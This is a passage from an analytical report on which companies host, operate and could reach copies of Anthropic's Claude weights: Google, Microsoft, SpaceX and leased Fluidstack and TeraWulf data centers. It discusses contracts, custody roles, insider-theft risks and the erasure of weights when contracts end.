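Google probably runs the model there, as Amazon does on Bedrock. Google controls the sign-in, the usage limits and the cloud the service runs in. But a cloud company can also sell a service that the model's developer runs, as AWS does with Claude Platform on AWS, so billing alone doesn't show who operates a service. Anthropic might deploy new versions itself in a part of Google Cloud that it administers, though Google would still run the underlying system software.

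If Google operates the service, Anthropic would depend on Google to notice a theft and delete retired models, as it depends on AWS for Bedrock.

The copies on the platform are probably less sensitive than those on the TPUs that Anthropic rents for itself. The platform needs only the models that Google sells, converted for serving, while the rented TPUs may also hold checkpoints and unreleased models, as Rainier's sites may. A thief who wanted the newest model would therefore do better to target the rented machines, even though outside customers can contact only the platform's machines.

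Withdrawing from platforms like this one would be expensive for Anthropic. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That share, which covers all the cloud companies together, comes to about $7.8 billion of the $16.3 billion in revenue for those six months.

### The minimum that Anthropic owes Google

The first version of the prospectus, from October 26, put Anthropic's minimum spending with Google at about $114.5 billion through July 2033. A week later, the amended version raised it to $121.3 billion for April 2026 to July 2033. The terms on shortfalls and cancellation are similar to Amazon's.

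Sean calculates that Anthropic has committed to pay Google an average of at least $16.5 billion a year, 50% more than its $11.0 billion minimum for Amazon, which it calls its primary cloud provider. Because these figures are minimums, actual spending could still be higher at Amazon. The commitment to Google makes it unlikely that Anthropic will move its weights out of Google Cloud before 2033.

Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) had earlier relayed a larger figure from The Information, a technology news site, which reported that Anthropic would spend $200 billion over five years. Zinner points out that the prospectus does not show whether both figures cover the same agreements. The larger one might include some of the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, or spending that Anthropic planned but did not guarantee.

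Alphabet, Google's parent company, discloses even less. Cape Fear Advisors found that Alphabet's 2026 filings never name Anthropic and refer only to "a private company". The contract is worth about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, so it matters much less to Google than to Anthropic.

### Google as shareholder, customer and rival

Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares under an agreement signed in March. Until December 2030, Anthropic can request up to $20 billion more if it meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its computing agreements with third parties. It had drawn none of this by June 30. Google also has an option to buy shares alongside the public offering, which would reduce the available financing by up to $10 billion.

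Amazon's further financing depends on the capacity Anthropic obtains under its agreements with Amazon. Google's conditions for further financing refer to agreements with other companies, so Google seems willing to support TPU capacity outside its own cloud. That support may go beyond buying shares, since 张 cites a report by The Information that Google has backed Anthropic's leases at five data center sites. A guarantor usually has to pay if the tenant doesn't, and some guarantees also let the guarantor take over the lease. If Google's guarantees do, a default by Anthropic could give Google control of data centers that Anthropic had kept outside Google's cloud.

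The agreements limit Google's ownership to 14.99%, although Google can waive the limit. Google held about 14% in June, according to 张, so it had little room to buy more under the limit. Like Amazon's shares, Google's carry almost no voting power, so its stake gives it no way to demand a copy of a model. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this Class N stock, held mainly by business partners, generally becomes voting stock if the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

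Google also buys Claude for its own use or products, while its Gemini models compete with Claude for customers and TPUs. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that its cloud suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs" and that what they learn about its business "could inform their competitive strategies". Even without reading the weights, a cloud company could use the number of chips in use, their power draw and the traffic between them to work out when Anthropic starts a large training run and roughly how much computing it takes.

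Google competes with Anthropic, so it has a motive to look at Claude's weights, but probably a weak one. It already builds its own models and could study Claude's answers as a paying customer, within the limits of its contract. If it secretly copied the weights, it would endanger a contract worth at least $121.3 billion, the value of its own shares and the trust of its other cloud customers. A dishonest employee or an intruder inside Google's network would not face those losses, and is the more likely threat.

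### Whether Google or Broadcom has a right to the weights

Published accounts of the prospectus don't mention any term that gives Google or Broadcom ownership of Claude's weights or a right to inspect them. The lender protections they describe are rent, cash in a restricted account, shares and the chips themselves. Google must have a license to serve Claude on its platform, but that license, like Amazon's, need not cover anything more.

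As with Amazon, the exhibits Rijo lists do not include the hosting agreement that would most likely contain terms on access and deletion. They do include a chip lease, but the published documents omit the price of each pod (a large group of chips) and the revenue targets for Google's financing.

Broadcom could also gain a financial interest in the weights without any right to use them. If Anthropic went bankrupt, a US court could approve the sale of its assets, including its models, to repay creditors. Broadcom would be one of those creditors if it held unpaid notes. Google could be another, because any financing that would push its stake past the ownership limit remains as notes. Such a sale is very unlikely while Anthropic has $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, the figure Sean gives from the amended prospectus.

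### Who holds the five roles at Google and Broadcom

Control of the encryption keys is the hardest role to assign. Google Cloud lets customers manage their own keys for stored data, so Anthropic may control the keys to its files there. Anthropic has a stronger reason to control the keys on the leased TPUs, because a landlord, an operator and a financing company all have some connection to the equipment.

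| Role | TPUs rented in Google Cloud | Claude on Google's platform | TPUs leased through Broadcom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owns the building | Google (probably, at most sites) | Google (probably, at most sites) | Outside landlords |
| Owns the chips | Google (probably) | Google (probably) | A special-purpose company for the first part; Broadcom or similar companies for the rest (probably) |
| Runs the low-level system software | Google | Google | Anthropic or the site's operator, with code from Google (probably) |
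| Holds the encryption keys | Unknown | Google (probably) | Anthropic (probably) |
| Runs the model service | Anthropic | Google (probably) | Anthropic |

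## Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceXAI: Claude on Nvidia hardware

Amazon and Google run chips of their own design, but Nvidia mostly sells its GPUs to other companies, so many companies can host copies of Claude on Nvidia hardware. One is Microsoft, which sold Claude for months before offering to host it. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, also rents GPUs to Anthropic while developing a competing model, Grok.

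### The November 2025 agreement

On November 18, 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it would buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and contract for up to 1 GW more. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Microsoft also agreed to sell Claude to developers through its Foundry platform and to keep offering it in Copilot, its family of AI assistants. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in a video, "We will use Anthropic models. They will use our infrastructure."

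The announcement mentions up to 1 GW of extra capacity twice, once for Azure and once for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. These are more likely the same gigawatt than two separate ones, because Claude runs on Nvidia chips in Azure, although Axios treated them as two similar amounts.

According to Zinner, the prospectus gives a larger commitment of at least $44.9 billion in spending with Microsoft through May 2033. Counted from November 2025, that minimum averages about $6 billion a year, much less than Amazon's $11.0 billion or Google's $16.5 billion. The cancellation terms are like Amazon's and Google's, except that Anthropic can also drop any capacity that Microsoft never delivered.

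These sums do not show where requests from Foundry and Copilot customers are processed. Anthropic buys machines from Microsoft, and Microsoft's customers buy Claude, but for months those customers' requests did not run on those machines.

### Foundry sold Claude before Azure hosted it

When Claude became available in Foundry in November 2025, customers signed in through Microsoft, sent their requests to an Azure address and paid through their Azure bill, but the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure. In June 2026, Anthropic's developer guide *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* still described the arrangement as "a commercial integration for billing and access through Azure". Microsoft's systems could check a customer's identity, count the usage and pass the request along without a copy of the weights.

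Customers noticed the difference. In April, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, 2026), a question on Microsoft's help forum, contrasted Foundry with Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, where Claude runs on the cloud provider's own infrastructure. A week later, *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026) cited Microsoft documentation stating that Microsoft managed identity, billing and the programming interface, while Anthropic ran the models.

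"Anthropic's infrastructure" is a loose term, since Anthropic rents most of its hardware. It could mean a Trainium chip in an Amazon data center, a TPU in Google's cloud, or even an Azure machine that Anthropic rents for its own use. The phrase identifies who operates the service, but not who could reach the weights through the underlying hardware.

In June 2026 Microsoft released Claude in Foundry for general use, running in Azure on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra systems. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, the first two models on Azure were Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Microsoft's cloud therefore held copies of Claude by then. The earlier arrangement continued as a second option, "hosted on Anthropic". Tech Wire Asia (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reported that data may leave Azure under this option.

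Anthropic runs the service under both options, whereas AWS runs Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic's own software therefore loads the weights on Azure, and its staff can watch for unusual behavior there and delete a retired model themselves. Microsoft is still a custodian because it runs the layers beneath that software, but Anthropic relies less on Microsoft than on AWS to notice a theft.

The choice of models on Azure has grown slowly. The late November version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists 18 models, seven of which can run on Azure, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When a model is available on both Azure and Anthropic's infrastructure, Foundry uses the Azure copy by default. All six Fable and Mythos models, which include Anthropic's strongest, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

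Anthropic gives no reason for keeping Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 off the Azure option. A general refusal to let cloud companies run its strongest models can't explain it, because AWS runs both on Bedrock. The reason might be conversion work or a shortage of suitable machines, and their absence would also fit the claim that Microsoft's data centers are less secure. But the list covers only what customers can select in Foundry, so Anthropic could still run Fable on Azure capacity that it rents for itself.

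The distinction has cost Microsoft some business. InfoQ (2026) relayed a consultant's account of a client, a large Dutch bank, that forbade using Claude through Foundry because of how the service handled data.

### Copilot changed its contracts first and its machines later

Microsoft added Claude to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, in September 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025) quotes Microsoft's warning at the time that data sent to Claude was processed "outside all Microsoft‑managed environments and audit controls". The weights that Copilot used were therefore on machines that Microsoft didn't manage.

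On January 7, 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a contractor that handles customers' data under Microsoft's terms. The change gave customers Microsoft's contractual protections, but it didn't move Claude's weights into Azure. Microsoft continued to exclude Claude from its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to store and process European customers' data within the European Union and the European Free Trade Association. In June, *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* (Berry, 2026) reported that Copilot data still left Azure for Anthropic's servers in Amazon's and Google's data centers, mostly in the United States. Berry is an independent analyst and Microsoft has not named those data centers, but the report fits what Microsoft has published. If Berry is right, a Microsoft customer who asks Copilot for help with an Excel spreadsheet could get the answer from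 a copy of Claude running on an Amazon chip.

The machines that run Claude for Copilot are changing too, at least for European customers. Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, promised that Copilot would process these customers' Claude requests inside the boundary by the end of the year. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) says the move will start in December. On December 9, Microsoft will also turn Claude on for European organizations that haven't opted out. Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, reported the same date for Britain. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 will stay off by default, under a separate setting.

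The boundary's promise requires copies of Claude to be on machines in Europe, but Microsoft doesn't have to own the machines. Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, wrote that Claude would join other models there, "including Microsoft-operated models", but did not say who would operate Claude. Azure is the most likely host, since Anthropic already runs Claude there for Foundry, but European machines that Anthropic rents from Amazon or Google might also qualify.

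Some Claude requests from GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, may run in Google's cloud. A proposed change to GitHub's documentation lists Anthropic and Google Cloud among the companies that host models for Copilot, but this is weak evidence because it is a draft copied on a mirror site.

| Date | Where customers got Claude | Where it ran |
| --- | --- | --- |
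| September 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outside Microsoft-managed systems |
| November 2025 | Foundry preview | Anthropic's infrastructure |
| January 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, under Microsoft's terms | Amazon and Google data centers, according to Berry |
| June 2026 | Foundry, "hosted on Azure" | Azure, with Anthropic as operator |
| June 2026 | Foundry, "hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic's infrastructure, possibly outside Azure |
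| December 2026 (planned) | Microsoft 365 Copilot in the EU and EFTA | In the EU or EFTA, on machines whose owner Microsoft hasn't named |

### What Nvidia's engineers do for Claude

The November 2025 agreement also began what Anthropic called its first deep technology partnership with Nvidia. The two companies' engineers will work to make Claude run faster and more cheaply on Nvidia's hardware, and to adapt future Nvidia designs to Claude.

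The companies didn't list the tasks these goals involve, but the usual ones are well known. Speeding up a model takes the same kind of tuning as converting it for a new chip. To decide how much memory to attach to the next chip and how fast to make its connections, designers need measurements from the current one, such as how much memory a long conversation occupies and which links are busiest. As with the work of Amazon's chip designers, most of this can be done without the trained weights, though it can expose details of Claude's architecture.

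Unlike Amazon, which designs chips and also runs the servers that use them, Nvidia sells GPUs to buyers who install them, and it ordinarily has no login to the servers afterward. Nvidia would become a host if it ran a data center that held a copy of Claude, but designing the hardware or owning Anthropic shares doesn't make it one.

Nvidia supplies code that handles readable weights, including the GPU's firmware, its driver and many of the libraries that do the arithmetic. This code runs at Microsoft, SpaceX and any other host that uses Nvidia GPUs, so one serious flaw could expose Claude's weights at several companies at once. As with Google's TPU software, an attacker would still have to get the weights out through the host's network. Nvidia also makes confidential computing features, which are meant to keep the host from reading the weights.

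### SpaceX's Colossus data centers

SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, earlier this year, according to Verdict. On May 6, Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that this capacity is more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts, due online within the month.

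Later that month the companies added capacity at a second site, Colossus II. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), citing a SpaceX filing, reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all. By June the agreements covered about 325,000 GPUs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

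The total kept rising. At the end of September, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) relayed a Reuters figure of up to $84.5 billion. Four weeks later, Anthropic's prospectus put the total at up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. Anthropic expects SpaceX to finish delivering the capacity this month, after which the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is more than the average yearly minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined.

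At June's price per GPU, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs. The actual number is probably lower because newer chips rent for more. Even so, SpaceX may soon hold more working copies of Claude than Microsoft, although Microsoft's agreement is older and better known.

Anthropic wanted the first SpaceX capacity for serving customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that the capacity would let Anthropic raise usage limits on its products, and Ji names Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Serving also suits Colossus 1. Citing Bloomberg, Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) reported that SpaceX had trouble with network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers for work on Grok. These faults hamper a training run that spans several sites but matter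 much less for serving, because each group of chips answers requests from its own copy of the model.

No published source confirms what Anthropic does with the newer capacity. SpaceX plans to have more than a million GPUs running at Colossus II by the end of the year, most of them Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. Such hardware could also handle training or rollouts. Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on research and development, so it would be surprising if a site this expensive held only released models.

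### A host that is training Grok

According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting out capacity there. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have competing models, but they have long experience running machines for rivals. SpaceX is new to the cloud business, and the staff who maintain Anthropic's GPUs may work closely with the people developing Grok.

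How much those staff could access depends on how the servers are rented. SpaceX calls its contracts "Cloud Services Agreements", which suggests that it supplies running machines and not just hardware. Cloud companies often rent GPUs as "bare metal", meaning whole servers with no hypervisor, on which the tenant installs its own operating system. That would be practical at Colossus 1, since Anthropic rented all of it. Anthropic would then control most of the software, and a SpaceX technician could not simply read the server's memory through a hypervisor.

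The host would still have the management controller, a separate computer on each server that can restart the machine, replace its firmware or start it from another disk. Using it to steal weights would be difficult to hide because restarting the server would interrupt Anthropic's work. A restart would also normally clear the GPU's memory, and encrypted drives would be unreadable. The host could attract less attention by installing altered firmware during routine maintenance and waiting for Anthropic to load a model. To detect that, Anthropic itself would have to check the firmware before sending the machine a decryption key.

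SpaceX has a strong financial reason to prevent such an attack. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors considers the identification sound but not certain. As at Google, the more plausible threat is an employee or intruder who doesn't bear the company's losses.

| Role | Azure machines running Claude | SpaceX's Colossus sites |
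| --- | --- | --- |
| Owns the building | Microsoft (probably, at most sites) | SpaceX (probably) |
| Owns the chips | Microsoft (probably) | SpaceX |
| Runs the low-level system software | Microsoft | SpaceX, or SpaceX and Anthropic together |
| Holds the encryption keys | Unknown | Unknown |
| Runs the model service | Anthropic | Anthropic (probably) |

The Azure column covers both Foundry's Azure option and any capacity Anthropic rents for its own use. When a Foundry customer chooses "hosted on Anthropic", the roles are the same as for whichever host Anthropic uses. Nvidia has none of the five roles in either column.

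### Ending the SpaceX agreements

Anthropic's commitments to the three big clouds are hard to get out of, but either side can end the SpaceX agreements early. The first non-cancelable periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, so the earliest exits are around early April and at the end of May that year. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

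This makes it easier for Anthropic to leave if it loses confidence in SpaceX's security, but it also lets SpaceX take its machines back. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. A server that held Claude could therefore be used to train Grok a few months later.

Neither side appears eager to end the arrangement. In November Musk suggested that Anthropic might want another 10 GW, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). That is more than 30 times the capacity of Colossus 1.

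### Erasing copies when a contract ends

SpaceX did not file its agreements with Anthropic as public exhibits, on the grounds that they were ordinary business contracts. No public terms on erasing Claude's weights have turned up. The agreements may well include such terms, since a departing tenant would normally insist on them, but outsiders can't tell who must erase the weights, how soon, or what proof the host must give.

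The working copies disappear when the power goes off, but stored copies are harder to erase. A solid-state drive spreads data over spare memory cells to even out wear, so overwriting a file can leave the old version behind. An operator has to use the drive's built-in erase command, destroy the drive or, if the data was encrypted from the beginning, destroy the key. Backups, caches in shared storage and crash reports can also contain weights, and the two companies may not have a complete list of these copies.

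Ninety days is plenty of time for this if the companies part on good terms. In a dispute, SpaceX could cut off Anthropic's remote access before Anthropic had deleted anything. Encryption would still protect the stored weights, provided Anthropic holds the keys elsewhere and withdraws them. Where Anthropic runs the service, as it does on Azure, it can also delete its files as it retires models, which leaves less to remove at the end.

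Proving that no copy remains is much harder than deleting the known ones. A certificate of destruction covers a specific drive, and an inspection covers only the systems examined. If someone at the host had copied unencrypted weights out of memory a year earlier, Anthropic could erase every file at the site and destroy every key without affecting that copy. Erasure protects against carelessness and later users of the hardware, but to stop a dishonest host, Anthropic has to keep the weights out of the host's reach while the model is running.

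## Fluidstack and Anthropic Direct: data centers leased for Anthropic

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all rent computers to Anthropic and compete with it in AI. To depend on them less, Anthropic also leases buildings and chips separately and pays contractors to run the sites. The first public step came on November 12, 2025, when Anthropic (2025) announced it would spend $50 billion on data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a young data center company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called this Anthropic's first major data center project outside its cloud partners.

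The prospectus calls this approach Anthropic Direct and projects that it will make up "a growing share" of spending on computing. According to Global Data Center Hub's report on the filing, the first such facility began operating this year, so at least one of these buildings probably already holds copies of Claude.

### Lake Mariner in New York

Neither company named a site in its announcement. The New York site is probably Lake Mariner, a campus in Somerset owned by TeraWulf, which started in bitcoin mining. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, lists Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, as the users of "Fluidstack Lake Mariner".

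TeraWulf constructs the buildings and leases space in them to Fluidstack. It measures that space in megawatts of "critical IT capacity", the power available to the computers, because a tenant like Fluidstack pays for electricity and cooling delivered to the racks as much as for floor area. TeraWulf had 60 MW running at the end of March (TeraWulf, 2026). The Block's *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining* reports that a third building, CB-3, raised the total to 102 MW, and that its completion activated $600 million of Google's credit support for Fluidstack's lease. Fluidstack's space therefore probably begins with CB-3, and the first 60 MW probably serves G42.

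On that reading, Fluidstack had about 42 MW by the summer, enough at roughly a kilowatt per chip for some 40,000 TPUs and thousands of working copies of a model. Another 336 MW was under construction in two more buildings, CB-4 and CB-5, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf’s AI Leasing Revenue Reaches 71% as Data Center Shift Accelerates*. TeraWulf expected the first hall in CB-4 to start earning rent in late September and the first in CB-5 to get power in early 2027. *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that TeraWulf's lease revenue nearly doubled from the second quarter to the third, so tenants were probably taking over more space. In November, EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026) still showed active construction beside the finished buildings.

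### Texas and Louisiana

The Texas site is harder to identify. Converge Digest links Fluidstack's work for Anthropic, through a $1.4 billion lease guarantee, to Cipher Mining (now Cipher Digital), which owns the Barber Lake campus in West Texas. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Cipher extended the lease there to 20 years and earned its first revenue from high-performance computing leases in the third quarter. The timing fits Anthropic's plan to open sites during 2026, but the evidence connecting Barber Lake to Anthropic is indirect.

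Abernathy, also in Texas, is another candidate. TeraWulf left a joint venture with Fluidstack this summer, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026). On an earnings call, TeraWulf (2026) described an agreement to sell its interest in the Abernathy venture, which is very likely the same deal. A sale like this can give a building a new part-owner while the tenant and its machines stay in place. To control who its landlords are, Anthropic would need its leases, or Fluidstack's, to give it a say over such sales.

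Augment lists Louisiana among the reported locations for the leased TPUs. The Louisiana site is probably River Bend, a campus the developer Hut 8 is building. In November Hut 8 (2026) reported that its contracted projects were advancing toward delivery.

A landlord can start charging rent before the tenant has installed anything, so revenue at Barber Lake or Lake Mariner shows only that the tenant has taken over the space. The chips and the weights may arrive weeks or months later.

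### Kentucky, Theseus and the power supply

In newer agreements, Anthropic leases data centers directly instead of through Fluidstack. TeraWulf (2026) announced a 20-year lease with Anthropic for about 401 MW at its Justified Data Campus in Hawesville, Kentucky. The site already has a working substation. TeraWulf expects to hand over the first space in the second half of 2027 and the rest in early 2028. *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Google guarantees these leases too.

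Macquarie and GIC will own their sites through a platform called Theseus Infrastructure. Macquarie (2026) announced that it would "develop, operate and lease" data centers for Anthropic, so the landlord may also be the facility operator. Anthropic will be the "anchor tenant", which normally means the largest tenant but not necessarily the only one, although the partners promise to design each facility around Anthropic's needs.

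| Site | Landlord | Tenant | Status in late 2026 | Evidence that it is for Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | Fluidstack | Partly open | Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user |
| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher Digital | Fluidstack (probably) | Earning rent | Indirect |
| Abernathy, Texas | Joint venture that TeraWulf is leaving | Fluidstack (probably) | Unclear | Weak |
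| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | Fluidstack (probably) | Under construction (probably) | Augment lists the state but no site |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | TeraWulf | Anthropic | Opens from late 2027 | TeraWulf's own statement |
| Theseus sites | Macquarie funds and GIC | Anthropic | In planning | Joint statement by the companies |

Anthropic is also taking on part of the power supply. It took over the San Antonio company OnePWR's orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The 1.7 GW is about four times the computing capacity of the Kentucky campus. Global Data Center Hub adds that some planned sites will depend on on-site gas plants, with Anthropic paying for the fuel.

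A power company can't read the weights. Remotely, it can at most cut the supply, which would interrupt the service and clear the chips' memory. But a gas plant inside the fence brings in fuel deliveries and mechanics, and someone has to keep both away from the data halls.

### Leasing the building first and the chips later

Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic obtains data center space and chips separately, rather than together through a cloud contract. The prospectus describes a strategy of securing data center space early "while deferring larger accelerator investments". Anthropic commits to a building while it is still under construction, decides later which chips to put in it, and leases the chips from another company.

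The Kentucky lease is worth $19 billion over 20 years, or about $2.4 million per megawatt a year. Anthropic's cloud contract with Nscale, a London company that supplies running machines, will cost $45 billion over six years for 460 MW, or about $16 million per megawatt a year. Most of the difference pays for chips and the people who keep them working.

Forlini reports $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic Direct. This is the amount of the five-year TPU lease, so most or all of it pays for chips. Some of Anthropic's power and facility terms run 20 years.

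Over 20 years, a building could therefore go through four sets of chips. Each time the chips are replaced, crews enter the data halls and drives that may have held weights leave the building. Amazon and Google manage this work in their own data centers, but in these leased ones Anthropic and its contractors are responsible for it.

### Which custody roles change hands

If Anthropic moves a model from TPUs in Google Cloud to TPUs in a building like Lake Mariner, a landlord owns the building instead of Google, and a leasing company owns the chips. Fluidstack or another operator probably takes over on-site repairs. Anthropic takes on none of these roles and continues to run the model service.

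Anthropic can take more control of the two remaining roles, managing the low-level system software and holding the encryption keys. Holding the keys protects the weights much better if Anthropic also administers the machines, because another operator with full access could wait until a server had received its key and then read the weights.

The security of the weights at these sites therefore depends largely on whether Fluidstack only maintains the sites or also administers the servers. If it only maintains the sites, Anthropic's engineers would install the operating system remotely and keep the passwords for each server's management controller. Fluidstack (2025) describes its business as deploying infrastructure for AI labs, governments and enterprises, which fits either arrangement.

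Some evidence suggests that Anthropic runs the servers itself. In June, the St Louis Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, summarizing The Information, reported that Anthropic planned to "lease and operate" its own data centers and had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases. In October, the prospectus described partners as managing the facilities. Both can be true if Anthropic operates the computers and its partners manage the buildings. Anthropic could also have changed its plans in between, or the arrangement could differ from site to site.

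| Role | TPUs in Google Cloud | TPUs under Anthropic Direct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owns the building | Google (probably, at most sites) | A landlord such as TeraWulf |
| Owns the chips | Google (probably) | A leasing company |
| Repairs machines on site | Google | Fluidstack or another operator (probably) |
| Runs the low-level system software | Google | Anthropic (probably) or the operator |
| Holds the encryption keys | Unknown | Anthropic (probably) |
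| Runs the model service | Anthropic | Anthropic |

### Whether Anthropic gains control

If Anthropic does administer the servers, leasing avoids two security risks of cloud data centers. In a cloud data center, a competitor's engineers can manage the machines from anywhere, and a single misused administrator account might reach many of them. In a leased building running Anthropic's own system software, nobody at a rival has such an account. There are also no outside customers renting virtual machines on the same servers, so an attacker can't rent one and try to break through the hypervisor to reach Claude.

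Google is still involved in these data centers. It backs the rent at Lake Mariner and in Kentucky and supplies software for the TPUs, and TeraWulf reported in the spring that it was coordinating with Fluidstack and Google on fitting out the New York campus. ServerNews' *Партнёр Anthropic — компания Fluidstack привлекла $830 млн с оценкой $7,5 млрд* (2026) also describes Fluidstack as Google-backed. These ties make Anthropic less independent of its rival than the name Anthropic Direct suggests, although they don't give Google a login to the servers.

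The operators also have much less experience securing data centers than the cloud companies. Google and Amazon have spent years defending theirs against intelligence services and their own dishonest employees. Fluidstack closed its Series A, usually a startup's first large investment round, only this July, at $830 million. TeraWulf and Cipher come from bitcoin mining, where the machines contain nothing worth copying and an intruder would mostly want the hardware or electricity.

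When a server arrives, someone has to confirm that nobody altered its firmware on the way from the factory. A technician then installs it and connects its management controller to a network that outsiders can't reach. For the next five years, someone must install security updates, review the access logs and notice if the server starts sending out unusual amounts of data. When a drive fails, someone must destroy it or make sure its contents are unreadable. Google does nearly all of this in its own cloud with its own staff and procedures. Under Anthropic Direct, a landlord may control the gate, Fluidstack may handle the server, and Anthropic has to find out whether each company has done its part.

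Construction makes a data center harder to secure. At Lake Mariner, crews were still working on new buildings while others were in use. Before a tenant moves in, a worker with access to cable routes could hide a device on the links that will carry weights from storage to the chips. Encrypting that traffic would defeat a simple tap, but Anthropic would have to set up the encryption itself instead of relying on a cloud company's network.

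Anthropic is also pressing partners to speed up $530 billion of data center leases, according to Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*. The reason is cost. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. Each week spent inspecting a building before it opens may therefore mean another week of renting expensive machines.

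The landlords' public reports create a smaller problem, which is that a spy could use them to decide where to apply for a job. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 are publicly traded, so they tell investors which buildings are opening, how large they are and when they will be ready. Amazon and Google rarely give that much detail about where a particular customer's machines are.

Anthropic Direct probably makes it harder for a rival cloud company to reach the weights but easier, at least in the first few years, for a person inside the building. That is a good tradeoff if Anthropic runs the system software, because an administrator can copy memory remotely, while physically stealing weights from running chips is difficult and risky. If Fluidstack runs the software, Anthropic has mainly replaced an experienced custodian with a newer one.

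### What the companies say about security at the sites

Anthropic and Fluidstack both praised Fluidstack's speed when they announced the sites, but neither announcement mentions guards, background checks, visitor rules or hardware inspections. The omission is weak evidence about security at the sites, since the announcements were mainly about jobs and investment, and the contracts may set strict rules. Converge Digest calls the campuses "ring-fenced" in the sense that other tenants can't use up their capacity, not that they are protected from intruders.

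The companies expect about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs, which gives a rough idea of how many people will have access. Fluidstack puts the average permanent salary at nearly $144,000, which suggests that many of the permanent employees will be engineers and skilled technicians who work close to the machines. In their announcements, the companies don't say who will employ these workers or check their backgrounds. If Fluidstack hires them, Anthropic would need a contractual right to reject a candidate or remove someone from a site.

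### Smaller hosts and the AMD chips

Anthropic also rents computing capacity from several smaller cloud companies. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists at least $475 billion in cloud computing commitments, of which $389.9 billion goes to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. The other $85 billion or so includes deals with Nscale and Lambda.

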